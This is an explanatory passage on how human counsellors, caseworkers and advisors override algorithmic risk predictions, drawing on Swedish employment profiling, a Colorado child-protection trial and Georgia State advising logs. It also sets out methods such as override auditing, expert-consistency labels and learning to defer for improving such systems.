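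According to Berman and colleagues, counsellors also saw a ranking of the ten factors that had mattered most. Rambjer dates such a list to the model that replaced this one in April 2023, so it is uncertain what the counsellors in her study saw. The list did not show whether each factor raised or lowered the person's estimated chances of finding work. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* gives the example of a 50-year-old, unemployed for two weeks, whom the system rates as too close to a job to need assistance. The explanation may list age as a factor, although age lowered the person's estimated chances and the short spell of unemployment decided the result. The agency had also programmed the list to always show the length of unemployment first, whatever its importance in the case.

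In 15 interviews with managers, strategists and counsellors in 2021, some interviewees called the system a black box. A simpler model might have lost little or no accuracy. The agency had tested two, which scored 66% and 74%, compared with 68% for the neural network. The comparison is rough because the simpler models instead predicted how long people would be unemployed.

Counsellors would plausibly have chosen their overrides better with more information, but nobody has tested this in Sweden. Since April 2023 counsellors have been able to override in any direction without approval, and the agency puts the new model's accuracy at 74.9%. Rambjer's data end in December 2022, so they cannot be used to judge whether overrides have improved.

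### A child-protection trial with a better result

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial with child-protection workers in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five met each weekday morning to discuss reports of possible abuse or neglect, and sent an investigator in about 30% of cases. For a random half of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

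The researchers measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Injury-related admissions were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, at about 13 per 100 children compared with 17, but this difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit was better by 0.05 standard deviations, which narrowly meets that standard. The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not the method of combining them. The evidence of a benefit is therefore reasonably good but not overwhelming.

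Workers chose different children to investigate when they saw the score, but they were not just obeying it. They investigated no more families than before and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. When the team had seen the score, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% otherwise. The children these teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards.

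The disagreements are clearest among children with the top score of 20 whom workers did not investigate. When teams could not see the score, these children later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. When teams saw the score and still decided against an investigation, the difference was about 0.1. The children whom workers knowingly chose not to investigate despite the top score therefore mostly turned out to be at little more than average risk. Forcing workers to investigate every such child would have added many visits and probably prevented little harm.

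Grimon and Mills explain this partly by the difference between risk and the benefit of an investigation. The score summarised a family's history, and 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have achieved little. Workers also knew the current allegation, which the score left out. Their training included the case of a child with no history but a clear report of sexual abuse, which the law required them to investigate whatever the score. In their notes, teams with access to the score wrote more about custody, other children in the home and recent changes. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. The score may have saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to think about its current situation.

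The law did not permit a trial in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills used the families in the comparison group to estimate whether it would have done better than workers who saw its score. The selective labels problem applies here too, because nobody knows how children would have fared if the algorithm had reversed the workers' decisions. The researchers assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom workers had investigated but the algorithm would have passed over would have been no worse off without the investigation. They then tried a range of values for how much an investigation helps. For realistic values, workers with the score still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

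In the Colorado trial, the score seems to have narrowed a racial gap in people's decisions, whereas in Sweden people narrowed a gap affecting immigrants in the system's recommendations. Without the score, the Colorado workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With it, the rates were similar. The sample contained only about 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

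### Why the results differ

The two studies make different comparisons. The Colorado trial compared workers who could see a score with workers who could not. Rambjer compared the results of Swedish counsellors who had seen a recommendation with the results they would have had if they had always followed it. Her data include no counsellors working without the system, who might have done worse still. It can be true both that a system helps people decide and that people sometimes do worse by departing from its advice. The only question both studies address is whether people with a system do better than the system alone. The Swedish answer is no, at least in the short run, and the Colorado answer is a tentative yes.

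One reason is probably the information available to the humans. The Colorado teams had a new allegation for every child, and the developers had deliberately left such information for the workers to assess. Swedish counsellors met a stranger remotely and had a list of standard questions. They sometimes learned something decisive, such as that the client was about to start a job, but for many clients they may have had little to add to the system's 26 inputs. The college advisors in Georgia are in a better position because they see the same students repeatedly.

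Workers in Colorado also knew what the score measured and could look up nearly all of the information behind it, so they had some chance of noticing when a score did not fit a family's history. Grimon and Mills cite earlier research, including De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), which found that experts can partly offset an algorithm's biases by considering context and aims that the algorithm leaves out. A Swedish counsellor could correct a wrong entry, but could not see whether the resulting score was 0.21 or 0.9.

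The remedies differ too. A team that overlooks a child in danger may miss the chance to prevent a serious injury by investigating. A Swedish programme may have only a small effect on whether someone finds work, and it takes up time they could have spent applying for jobs. If programmes help most clients only a little, counsellors have little to gain from working out who would benefit most, and every client they wrongly add loses some time.

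Finally, the Colorado workers decided in groups and had to agree. Grimon and Mills found tentative evidence that larger teams benefited more from the score, but team size was not randomly assigned and the differences in harm could be due to chance. Swedish counsellors decided alone. Judges in bail hearings also decide alone, and Angelova and colleagues found that their overrides made decisions less accurate on average. An employment service could cheaply test the effect of group decisions by sending a random sample of proposed overrides to a second counsellor before they take effect.

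## What do counsellors know that the system does not?

The child-protection workers in Colorado knew about the latest allegation, which the developers had deliberately left out of the score. Counsellors and college advisors seldom have such a clear advantage. Their knowledge beyond the data comes mostly from conversation, and few agencies record it in a form that can be studied. The advising trial at Georgia State University is an exception, because advisors logged each contact by ticking the advice they had given, often adding a comment. Schechtman and colleagues used these logs to examine whether advisors acted on information that an algorithm would not have had.

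### The trial and its results

The trial was part of a larger experiment at eleven public universities, called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS). It began in autumn 2016 with students who came from low-income families or were the first in their family to go to college. At Georgia State the evaluators selected 1,040 students, then removed those who were ineligible or had not enrolled, which left 994. All 994 had the university's ordinary advising, and a random half also had a dedicated advisor with about half the usual caseload, who contacted students without waiting for them to ask for help. Five advisors worked with these students during the trial and logged 5,269 meetings and 1,888 comments.

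*MAAPS Advising Experiment*, an independent evaluation by Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis (2023), found that after six years the graduation rate at Georgia State was 7 percentage points higher among students with the extra advisor. These students also accumulated more credits. No other university had a significant gain. Across all 10,037 students in the analysis, the programme had no detectable effect on graduation. At the University of California, Riverside, the share of students who stayed in college was 5 percentage points lower in the advised group.

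Georgia State may have done better because it ran the programme for the full six years, while the other ten universities stopped after three. Several of the others also struggled to keep their advisors and to hold caseloads down. But the result could plausibly be due to chance. Even if the programme had worked nowhere, there was about a one-in-four chance that at least one of the eleven universities would show a significant gain. Still, Georgia State was the most likely place to find an effect, because the programme was modelled on that university's earlier reforms.

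The gain at Georgia State was largest among Black students, whose graduation rate rose by 15 points. Rossman and colleagues note that Black students also received more advising than other students. Schechtman and colleagues compared racial groups more systematically, using 745 students, and found no significant differences in the programme's effect. However, their sample was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 18 points.

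Even if the gain is real, the trial can't show how much the advisors' judgement contributed to it. The students received more meetings, a degree plan and attention from someone watching the alerts, all at the same time. No group had the extra advisor without the software, or the software's alerts without anyone to interpret them. The researchers had to analyse the advised group on its own to learn about the advisors' judgement.

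### A test for outside information

They adapted a test from Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023). *Auditing for Human Expertise* studied emergency physicians treating patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. An algorithm must treat two patients alike if their data are alike. If a physician treats them differently, and the difference tends to match what later happens to them, the physician probably has information that the algorithm lacks. Alur and colleagues found evidence of this, and concluded that experts can be worth involving even when the algorithm is clearly more accurate than they are.

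At Georgia State, the test worked like this:

1. Choose one kind of advice and one outcome, such as reviewing the student's degree plan and getting a grade average of at least 3.5 that term.
2. Pair up students who looked nearly the same in the university's data when they enrolled, including their high-school grades, test scores, age and family finances.
3. Count the mismatches, meaning students who had the advice and missed the outcome, or who reached the outcome without the advice.
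4. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two students' advice but leave their outcomes alone. Count the mismatches again, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.

If the enrolment data fully explain the connection between the advice and the outcome, the real record should look like any of the shuffled ones. If the real record has fewer mismatches than almost all of them, the advice and the outcome are connected in a way the enrolment data don't explain.

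Suppose there are 20 pairs. In 12 of them, both students had the same advice or the same outcome, so a swap changes nothing. In each of the other eight, only one student had the advice and only one did well. If the student who had the advice was also the one who did well in seven of those eight pairs, the result is unlikely to be luck, because coin tosses would produce seven or eight matches only about 3.5% of the time.

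The researchers also tested for advice that was associated with bad outcomes. A good advisor may give some kinds of advice mainly to students in trouble, and many of those students will still have low grades afterwards.

An important weakness of the pairing is that two students who looked alike in September 2016 might look very different two years later, if one had failed three courses. An advisor who saw those grades and called the student in could pass the test without knowing anything that was not already on the university's computers. Schechtman and colleagues had term-by-term records but left them out of the matching because the test was not designed for such data. A pass therefore shows only that the advice reflected something beyond the enrolment data, not that the advisor knew more than an up-to-date warning system would.

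### What would count as expertise

An advisor can also have outside information and use it badly. Schechtman and colleagues therefore set out three conditions for what they call expertly targeted action. Take the student who could not walk long distances and needed a timetable with classrooms close together. Let *x* be the data the system has and *u* the fact that only the advisor knows, here the medical condition. The effect of the advice on students with that fact is

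effect(*u*) = P(good outcome | do(advice), *x*, *u*) − P(good outcome | do(no advice), *x*, *u*)

where "do" means that somebody sets the advice from outside, as in an experiment, rather than just observing who received it. The advice is expertly targeted if all of the following are true:

- It helps this student: effect(*u*) > 0.
- The advisor gave it because of the outside information: P(advice | do(*u*), *x*) > P(advice | do(not *u*), *x*).
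- It helps this student more than it would help a student without the condition: effect(*u*) > effect(not *u*).

Suppose a compact timetable raises the chance of good grades from 50% to 70% for students who have trouble walking, and from 70% to 71% for everybody else. An advisor who finds out which students have trouble walking and gives those students the compact timetables meets all three conditions. Steering a student into a course where everyone gets an A does not meet them, because that course would have worked just as well for anybody.

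No amount of ordinary record-keeping can establish that the conditions hold. The proof uses two situations that produce identical records. In an example with 800 students, the first situation has 400 with a hidden problem. The advisor discovers it and advises all 400, and they all do well. She also advises 200 of the others at random, and half of those do well. In the second situation, nobody has a hidden problem, and the advisor picks 600 students at random, of whom 500 do well. Students who get no advice do badly in both. Either way, the records show 600 advised students with 500 successes and 200 unadvised students with none, but only the first advisor has any expertise.

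A pass therefore means that the advice changed outcomes, that the advisor used outside information, or both. The test is less ambiguous for pure forecasts, because a forecast that nobody acts on can't affect what happens.

A failed test is not conclusive either. Expertly targeted advice should show a connection with outcomes, unless two effects happen to cancel exactly. But if the advice is rare, the connection may be too weak to detect. The logs used for the test record only two referrals to disability services, so even if both were expertly targeted, the test would have missed it.

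### Which kinds of advice passed

After removing students with missing data, the researchers had 424 students and 3,507 meetings. They tested 20 kinds of advice in both directions, and five passed after correction for the number of tests. The last column shows how many pairs differed in both the advice and the outcome, out of 800 pairs for grades and 700 for enrolment.

| Advice | Times given | Went with | Pairs for and against |
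|---|---|---|---|
| Develop or review a degree plan | 1,810 | Higher grades that term | 70 and 41 |
| Recommended schedule | 1,601 | Enrolling the next term | 24 and 8 |
| Make an appointment | 1,035 | Lower grades that term | 76 and 45 |
| Warning about degree progress | 666 | Lower grades that term | 63 and 35 |
| Correct the schedule | 503 | Lower grades that term | 55 and 32 |

These five categories make up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded pieces of advice, or 67%. Schechtman and colleagues use this share to estimate that two out of three interventions were "plausibly" expertly targeted. The estimate counts every piece of advice in a category that passed, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. For example, it would include all the degree-plan reviews even if half of them were pure routine.

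Several of the passes are also fragile. The result for recommended schedules depends on 32 pairs, and it was no longer significant (p = 0.16) when the researchers left out students assigned to one advisor whose ticks and comments often did not match. Degree-plan review passed at a grade threshold of 3.5 but not at 3.0 or 3.75. Only the advice to make an appointment, which accounts for 12% of all advice, passed at every grade threshold and when the researchers put back students whose transfer status was unknown. A cautious reader could put the share of plausibly expert advice anywhere between 12% and 67%.

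None of the 20 kinds of advice passed when the researchers tested first-year advice against graduation within four years of enrolling. They suspect, reasonably, that the gap in time was too long for a link to be detectable. But this leaves no direct link between the logged advice and graduation, the outcome that improved in the trial.

### What the advisors wrote down

The researchers read the comments because the numbers could not show why advisors acted. They looked for stated reasons in meetings with advice that had passed and in meetings with three kinds of advice that had clearly failed.

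Two students who wanted to postpone a maths course illustrate what the advisors added, since a database field for that wish would have had the same entry for both. One student felt uncomfortable in the course and wanted to take it in the summer, when they could give it more attention. The advisor agreed to a withdrawal because the student had already taken two summer classes. The other student wanted a break from maths but was short of credits. That student's advisor pushed them to take the course in the autumn, and the student gave in.

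Some comments concern students' plans. A student who hoped to transfer to Georgia Tech learned that not all of their computer science courses would count there. A pre-nursing student who was struggling with maths learned what grades the programme required. A third student was in college only because of pressure from their father and had promised to give it one year, so the advisor set out to find classes that might inspire them. Other comments concern students' troubles. One student had no permanent home, and another had missed an appointment while trying to recover a refund that had gone to the wrong bank.

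The comments help explain why three kinds of advice were associated with lower grades. When advisors told students to make an appointment, it was mostly because the students had missed one or never booked one. Most of the other reasons were also signs of trouble, such as failing to register, so the advice probably did not cause the low grades.

For the two most common kinds of advice, the comments are much weaker evidence. Advisors gave a reason for recommending a schedule in 243 comments, and in every one the reason was that the student had asked. Students who ask what to take next term are probably planning to come back, whatever the advisor says. Advisors tailored the schedule to the student in 81 cases, which the researchers think is an undercount because they required explicit evidence. Advisors worked on degree plans in 2,384 meetings but explained why in only six comments.

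Money troubles come up often, but mainly in advice that failed the test. Of the 65 reasons for telling students to address financial issues, 52 concerned a block on registration, usually for an unpaid bill. The advisor may have been the first person to explain the problem to the student, but the university already knew about it.

The most serious gap for studying overrides is that the researchers did not have the risk scores that advisors saw at the time. An advisor who called in a student was following the software if it had flagged that student and correcting it if it had rated the student as safe, but the logs do not show which. The logs also do not establish that advisors usually looked at the software's output. One advisor mentioned reviewing it, or similar benchmarks, in 495 comments, mostly in a standard template, while the two others with enough comments to compare did so five times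 between them.

The study is therefore evidence that advisors used outside information, but not that they were right to disagree with the system. More information does not guarantee better overrides. Bail judges see defendants in person and hear arguments that are not available to an algorithm, yet *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

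### What could become data, and what depends on trust

Some of what the advisors knew was outside the system only because nobody had connected the right records. The researchers coded 318 reasons across six kinds of advice, leaving aside schedules and degree plans:

| Reason in the comments | Mentions | Could it be data? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or unbooked appointments, or a standoffish manner | 109 | Mostly, from the booking system |
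| Registration blocked for financial reasons | 56 | Yes, from billing records, though not the cause |
| Wrong, disliked or failing course | 29 | Grades yes, discomfort hardly |
| Choice of major, often with career goals | 27 | Partly, if the student has decided |
| Course load too heavy or too light | 19 | Credits yes, other commitments partly |
| Health, family or transport problems | 8 | Only if the student discloses them |

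The other 70 reasons ranged from missing documents to plans to transfer. The first two rows account for about half of the total, and most of the information they describe is already held by an office on campus. Advisors also made up for slow records, for example when a student had earned credits elsewhere or taken a placement test whose result had not arrived. A university could fix much of this with better data links. Its advisors would then spend less time passing information between departments and have more time for matters that no department has on record.

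Motivation and career plans are harder to turn into data. A form could ask about them, but people answer forms with the consequences in mind, as Polish job seekers did after the profiling questions leaked. People may also not have an answer until they talk to a counsellor. One student told an advisor that they wanted to help people. The advisor challenged them to think about why and how, and suggested a fair where they could find organisations to work with. A questionnaire completed the day before would have recorded the student's vague wish, without the follow-up question that may have changed their thinking.

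A conversational AI system can ask follow-up questions too. Schechtman and colleagues accept that language models could gather some of this information, but think that clients may discuss sensitive matters only within a personal relationship. They did not test this. Some clients might tell a machine more than they would tell an official who can cut their benefits, while others would worry about where the transcript went.

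Counsellors depend most on trust when learning about health, housing and family problems. These problems make up only 8 of the 318 reasons, but advisors may have left some out of their notes to protect the student, much as the Danish caseworkers kept their private categories off the record. Turning such facts into data can also stop people from disclosing them. A student may tell an advisor who might help that they are sleeping on a friend's sofa, but keep quiet if the answer goes into a risk score. Job seekers have more reason to be guarded than students, because what they admit about their health or motivation can affect their income.

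Some counsellors also learn more than others. One of the Georgia State advisors noted students' moods or behaviour 94 times in 395 comments. Two colleagues, who kept mostly to courses and requirements, did so 56 times in about 1,200 comments. Schechtman and colleagues associate the first advisor's broader style with better graduation rates, but the differences between advisors were not statistically significant. With only three advisors, the effect of style also can't be separated from other differences between them. The comments may also reflect how much each advisor liked writing notes.

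The evidence is mixed on whether this knowledge makes advisors better at prediction. *Human versus Machine* compared advisors with an algorithm at predicting the quality of the colleges where students would enrol, using a national programme for high-achieving students from lower-income families. The advisors were slightly more accurate, and their advantage was concentrated among some of the students. In Sweden, counsellors' ratings of motivation and skills did not improve a statistical model's predictions.

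An agency that wants this kind of knowledge has to pay for the time counsellors need to acquire it. Schechtman and colleagues expect that colleges which buy such software to save on staff will not get Georgia State's results. The same reasoning applies to employment services. If an agency uses a prediction to justify shorter meetings, its counsellors will learn less of the information the system lacks and have less basis for overriding its predictions.

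## How can disagreements be used to improve the system?

When Marta's counsellor overrides the recommendation, Marta gets a better decision, but the system will still recommend coaching for the next bookkeeper who has been promised a job. To help that person too, the agency has to record what the counsellor knew and use it to change the data, the rules or the model. It can do this in at least six ways.

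| Route | What the agency records | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an input and rerun the prediction | Old and new entry, old and new result | The counsellor, at once |
| Code the reasons for overrides | A reason from a list, or typed text | Developers (missing facts), managers (bad rules) |
| Compare override rates | Overrides by office, direction and client group | Managers and auditors |
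| Retrain on outcomes | Help received and later employment | Developers |
| Retrain on decisions | Counsellors' final choices | Developers |
| Learn which cases to leave to the counsellor | The system's prediction, the counsellor's own judgement and the outcome | Developers and the head of the agency |

### Correcting the file

If Marta's file wrongly listed her last job as cleaner, her counsellor could correct the entry and run the prediction again, as counsellors in Sweden did. This might lift her above the cut-off without any change to the model. The agency learns more if it counts corrections by field. If counsellors change the occupation in 20% of files and the postcode in 1%, the agency should find out where the occupation data come from.

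Corrections can also introduce a bias, because counsellors look hardest at results that surprise them. Suppose errors make the client's prospects look too poor in 100 files and too good in another 100. If counsellors mostly question low scores, they might fix 60 of the first kind and 10 of the second. That would leave 40 files that understate the client's prospects and 90 that overstate them, and some of the clients in those 90 would miss out on help. Checking a random sample of files would reveal this imbalance.

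The log also doesn't show whether a new entry is a correction or an answer chosen to get a particular profile, a practice seen in Poland. Counsellors can help by noting the source of the entry, such as a certificate.

### Reasons as data

A list of reasons for disagreeing is most useful if it separates objections to the prediction from objections to the recommendation, because different people can act on them. Developers can look into "the client has a job offer that isn't in the file". Whoever buys courses should hear about "the course is too basic". "The client declined" may not require any change.

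Some of the reasons recorded for overrides suggest a bad rule rather than a bad model. In Sweden, more than 700 of the 3,161 overrides with a recorded reason concerned clients who were ineligible for the programme. If the agency could obtain the data, a simple eligibility check before the recommendation would fix this more directly than retraining the model.

A counsellor's reason for overriding the system may suggest that the model lacks a variable, but this is only a hypothesis. If hundreds of counsellors write "promised job", the agency can add a field for it, but it must then ask every client, or a random sample, whether they have been promised a job. If counsellors fill in the field only when they override, the model will be trained on who got an override rather than who has a job waiting. Developers also need to test whether the new field improves predictions for new clients.

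Counsellors asked why they disagreed with the system may pick whichever reason is least likely to raise questions, and every extra field takes time to fill in. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that an agency could instead infer from a counsellor's decisions which goals those decisions seem to serve, and compare these with its own. If a counsellor keeps giving places to people with middling scores, for example, the agency could ask whether the counsellor is trying to help those who would benefit most.

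### Comparing offices and groups

Override rates vary by chance, especially in small offices. If counsellors everywhere override 10% of recommendations, an office that handles 50 cases a month will usually have between one and nine overrides, or 2% to 18%. A fair comparison between offices needs more than 50 cases from each, from clients with similar scores and the same recommendation. It should also count overrides that add help separately from those that remove it, since one office may mostly add help while another with the same rate mostly removes it.

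A high override rate is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that there has been a mistake. For example, counsellors in one town may be overriding the system because a factory closed last month and the model still relies on last year's labour market data. In that case the agency should update the model for that region. Ranking offices by override rate would tend to discourage counsellors from making the overrides that reveal such problems.

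A low rate of changed recommendations isn't necessarily harmless either. Tschiatschek and colleagues trained classifiers on housing data to balance accuracy against two fairness goals, and found that quite different weightings of those goals led to the same decisions in at least 99% of cases. Counsellors who change only 1% of recommendations could therefore shift which goals the system serves.

To test what happens when decision-makers see only part of the population, the same researchers split the data in two and optimised the common goals separately in each part. Compared with a single optimisation across all the data, the overall result was somewhat better on one fairness goal and worse on the other. The differences were within the margin of error, but the mechanism is plausible, since an office can balance its own decisions between groups without knowing whether decisions are balanced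 nationally. Tschiatschek and colleagues propose showing counsellors continuously updated statistics on decisions across the whole agency.

### Retraining on what happened to clients

Outcomes have the advantage of not depending on anyone's opinion of the recommendation. AMS planned to update its model with them every year. But a model that predicts employment over two years can learn only from people who registered at least two years ago, so it is slow to reflect changes in the labour market.

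The more serious difficulty is selective labels, since nobody observes what would have happened under the other decision. Developers have to fill this gap, and how they do so can matter a great deal. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) examines an extreme case, the recovery of comatose patients after cardiac arrest. Of 2,676 patients, 1,650 had died after doctors withdrew life support, so nobody knows whether they would otherwise have recovered. The researchers tried ten ways of handling these patients, such as assuming that the doctors had been right or using estimates from a panel of experts. The resulting models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another put the chance above 10%.

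An employment service has a milder version of this problem when it predicts how people would fare without help. It could leave out everyone who took a course, or estimate their prospects from similar people who didn't. Testing the model on people who had no help won't show which choice was better.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued this line of work in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For each of 1,429 patients with unknown outcomes, three to five experts had independently estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had gone on. The researchers used these estimates as imperfect labels and reported results separately for patients with known and unknown outcomes. When their own model matched the experts more closely on the unknown cases, it was generally less accurate on the known ones. An agency could likewise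 ask three counsellors whether a course participant would have found work without the course. But it should not treat their answers as the truth, because the counsellors in Fribourg badly underestimated how long unemployment would last.

### How agreement becomes false confirmation

Counsellors' decisions are convenient for retraining because they are available at once and for every client, but they include any system errors that counsellors let pass. Suppose a system is right in 70 of 100 cases, and counsellors correct 5 of its 30 errors and never change a correct result. If their decisions are used as the correct answers, 25 of the 100 answers will be wrong.

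| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor accepts | 70 | 25 |
| Counsellor overrides | 0 | 5 |

The log shows 95% agreement. A manager who takes this as a measure of accuracy will believe that the system is right in 95 cases rather than 70. If developers then retrain the model on the final decisions, they will be treating the 25 errors that counsellors overlooked as correct labels. A new model that learns these decisions perfectly will be right in 75 cases, but further retraining may not improve it. If counsellors overlook the same 25 errors again, they will override nothing, and the log will show 100% agreement even though the system is wrong in a quarter of cases.

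Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, analyse this kind of self-confirming retraining. In their model,

quality of decisions made with the system = quality of the system + δ

where δ is what people add or take away. If retraining works perfectly, the next system starts at the quality of the last decisions. In the example δ is 5 in the first round and 0 in the second, so the process stops at 75. Sühr and colleagues call this a stable point. But δ can also be negative. If counsellors correct 5 errors and spoil 8 correct results, the next system will be right in only 67 cases, and later versions may be worse still. The agency can't tell the difference from its log, because in both situations the new model matches the decisions it learned from.

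To see what people do in practice, Sühr and colleagues gave 1,408 participants ten knapsack problems each. The task is to choose the items with the highest total value that fit within a weight limit, so the best answer is known. Participants saw suggestions from models of varying quality and improved on many of them. But some submitted answers worse than the suggestion, although comparing the two was fairly easy, and paying for good performance did not help. The researchers calculated that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the maximum value. Counsellors would probably do less well, because they can't add up the value of a decision before making it.

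### Finding the hidden errors

One remedy is to have counsellors judge a random sample of cases before they see the recommendation. Suppose there are only two options, and counsellors would correctly judge 60 of the 70 cases the system gets right and 15 of the 30 it gets wrong. They would then disagree with it in 25 cases (10 + 15) rather than 5. If a reviewer settled all 25 correctly, 15 wrong labels would remain instead of 25. The agency should store the first judgement separately from the final decision, because the sample is meant to measure errors even when counsellors later change their minds.

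A second remedy is to audit cases in which counsellor and system agreed. In the example, all the remaining errors are among the 95 agreements, so an agency that reviewed only overrides, as agencies may be inclined to do, would miss them. A careful reviewer who examined 20 of the agreements at random would find about five errors. The agency could then estimate that about a quarter of the 95 were wrong, and that the system was right in roughly 71 of 100 cases. This rough estimate is enough to show that 95% agreement does not mean 95% accuracy. The reviewer must not see the system's recommendation or the counsellor's decision. A reviewer who saw them might catch only one error in six, as the counsellors did, and would then find about one error in the 20 cases.

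Neither remedy catches mistakes that everyone makes. No reviewer can tell from a file whether coaching would have helped someone, and if counsellors, reviewers and developers all overrate a course, no disagreement will reveal the mistake. Detecting such mistakes requires a limited amount of randomisation. When counsellor and system disagree and neither has a decisive reason, the agency could choose between them by lottery. It could also offer a few places by lottery to people just above the cut-off whom both would have left to search alone. The lotteries would exclude clients like Marta, whose counsellor knows something decisive, and anyone with a legal right to a particular service.

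Such a trial needs about 1,600 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 50% in work in one group and 55% in the other. A small office could never run a trial that size, but Swedish counsellors overrode almost 18,000 recommendations in 2022, so a national agency could do it with a fraction of its disagreements.

### Learning from cases where experts agree

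If a firm cannot verify decisions, Sühr and colleagues advise it to train its model at least on those it has good reason to trust. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed a way to identify such decisions. They used data on 46,544 calls about possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's model predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Call workers wanted to identify any child at risk, including children whose families needed help but not separation. The predicted outcome was therefore narrower than the workers' aim, much as the outcome "in work within six months" ignores job quality.

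The method first trains a model to predict the worker's decision, *D* (1 for an investigation, 0 for none), from the recorded data, *x*:

f(x) = P(D = 1 | x)

It then collects the cases where this probability is below 5% or above 95% and the worker did what the model predicted. Only one worker handled each call, so the researchers could not compare workers' opinions directly. But if the data predict the decision almost perfectly, different workers have presumably been treating such cases alike.

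An exception arises when one person handles nearly all the cases of a certain type, perhaps on the night shift. The researchers therefore calculated how much each prediction would change if a single worker's cases counted slightly more. They kept a case only if the prediction barely moved, or if its support was spread over several workers. Call the remaining set *A*. The label for training the final model is

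- *D*, the expert's decision, if the case is in *A*
- *Y*, the observed outcome, if it is not

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that these labels are on average at least as close to the real aim as outcomes alone, if within *A* the experts' decisions match the aim at least as often as the outcomes do. Nobody can check this condition from the records, because the real aim isn't in them. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether the experts agree because they are right.

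In Allegheny County, the new model was better than the outcome-only model at identifying cases in which an investigator later confirmed the allegation or the family was offered services. It was about as good at predicting foster care. The researchers also simulated an emergency department, where they could define who really needed priority. The combined labels raised performance from about 0.80 to 0.86 on the ranking score that Estonia used, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method still worked when every simulated expert turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, because their decisions were not uniform enough to enter *A*. When every expert turned away all women, it learned the prejudice, and performance fell to 0.60.

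In employment services, the method could learn that counsellors almost always reject a certain course for a certain type of client. But it can't learn from an override like the one for Marta, because it uses only cases in which the recorded data were enough to predict the decision.

The Allegheny data also came from before the county introduced its model. Once a system is in use, counsellors who routinely accept its recommendations will look like experts who agree. In the 100-case example, many of the 25 hidden errors would probably pass the 95% test. An agency should therefore apply the method to decisions made before the launch, or to independent first judgements.

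### Learning which cases to leave to the counsellor

The methods so far try to improve the system's answer. Another approach is to train it to recognise when the counsellor's answer is likely to be better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, named this learning to defer. For each case *i*, the model either predicts (*s* = 0) or passes the case to a person (*s* = 1). Training minimises the total

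Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × error of the model's prediction + sᵢ × error of the person's decision]

An older approach, rejection learning, applies a fixed penalty for every case the model hands to a person, so the model hands over cases where its predictions are uncertain. Madras and colleagues point out that the person may be even worse at those cases. The Swedish system classified young people correctly only 56% of the time, so rejection learning would tend to send their cases to counsellors, whereas learning to defer would do so only if counsellors had judged young people better than the system had.

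Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule when every mistake counts equally. The system should defer if

P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(the most likely answer is right | x)

The model gives Marta a 40% chance of finding work within six months, so it predicts that she won't, which is right for 60% of people with her data. If counsellors are right about 65% of such people, the system should leave the case to them. For a client with a 10% chance, counsellors would have to be right at least 90% of the time. The framework can also account for the counsellor's time. If the agency values that time at ten percentage points of accuracy, Marta's case stays with the model, because 65 − 10 is less than 60.

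A computer can't easily minimise a count of mistakes, which jumps from 0 to 1, so Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth formula. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer, written ⊥, and have the model spread a total probability of 1 over all the answers. The loss for a case with true answer *y* and expert answer *m* is

−log p(y) − [m = y] × log p(⊥)

where [m = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Training thus always rewards the model for putting probability on the true answer, and rewards it for putting probability on "defer" only when the expert was right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises this loss on average will follow the best rule. They also showed why it can be a mistake to train the predictor first and add the deferral rule later. A simple model may do best by specialising in the clients whom experts misjudge,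 which it can't do if it learns to predict for everyone alike.

For each training case, the method needs the recorded data, the true outcome and the expert's independent answer. An override log lacks independent answers because counsellors had already seen the recommendation when they answered. Recording counsellors' judgements before they see the recommendation would supply them. Madras and colleagues used simulated decision-makers, so their results do not show how well the method would work with real counsellors.

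### What newer work adds

Leaving a case entirely to either the system or the counsellor loses information that only the other has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this with a task in which the machine has one feature and the expert has another. Even a rule that always picks whichever of them is right does badly when the answer depends on both features. The paper instead proposes that the system learn when to ask for human feedback. In Marta's case, the system could ask whether she has a job lined up and combine the answer with her work history.

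Another difficulty is that experts' reliability changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a test of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's system bases each deferral partly on how often the expert has recently been right. In simulations, it outperformed methods that assume constant reliability. But an employment service learns whether a counsellor was right only after months, far too late to detect changes within a day. It could at most track slow changes, such as a new recruit gaining experience.

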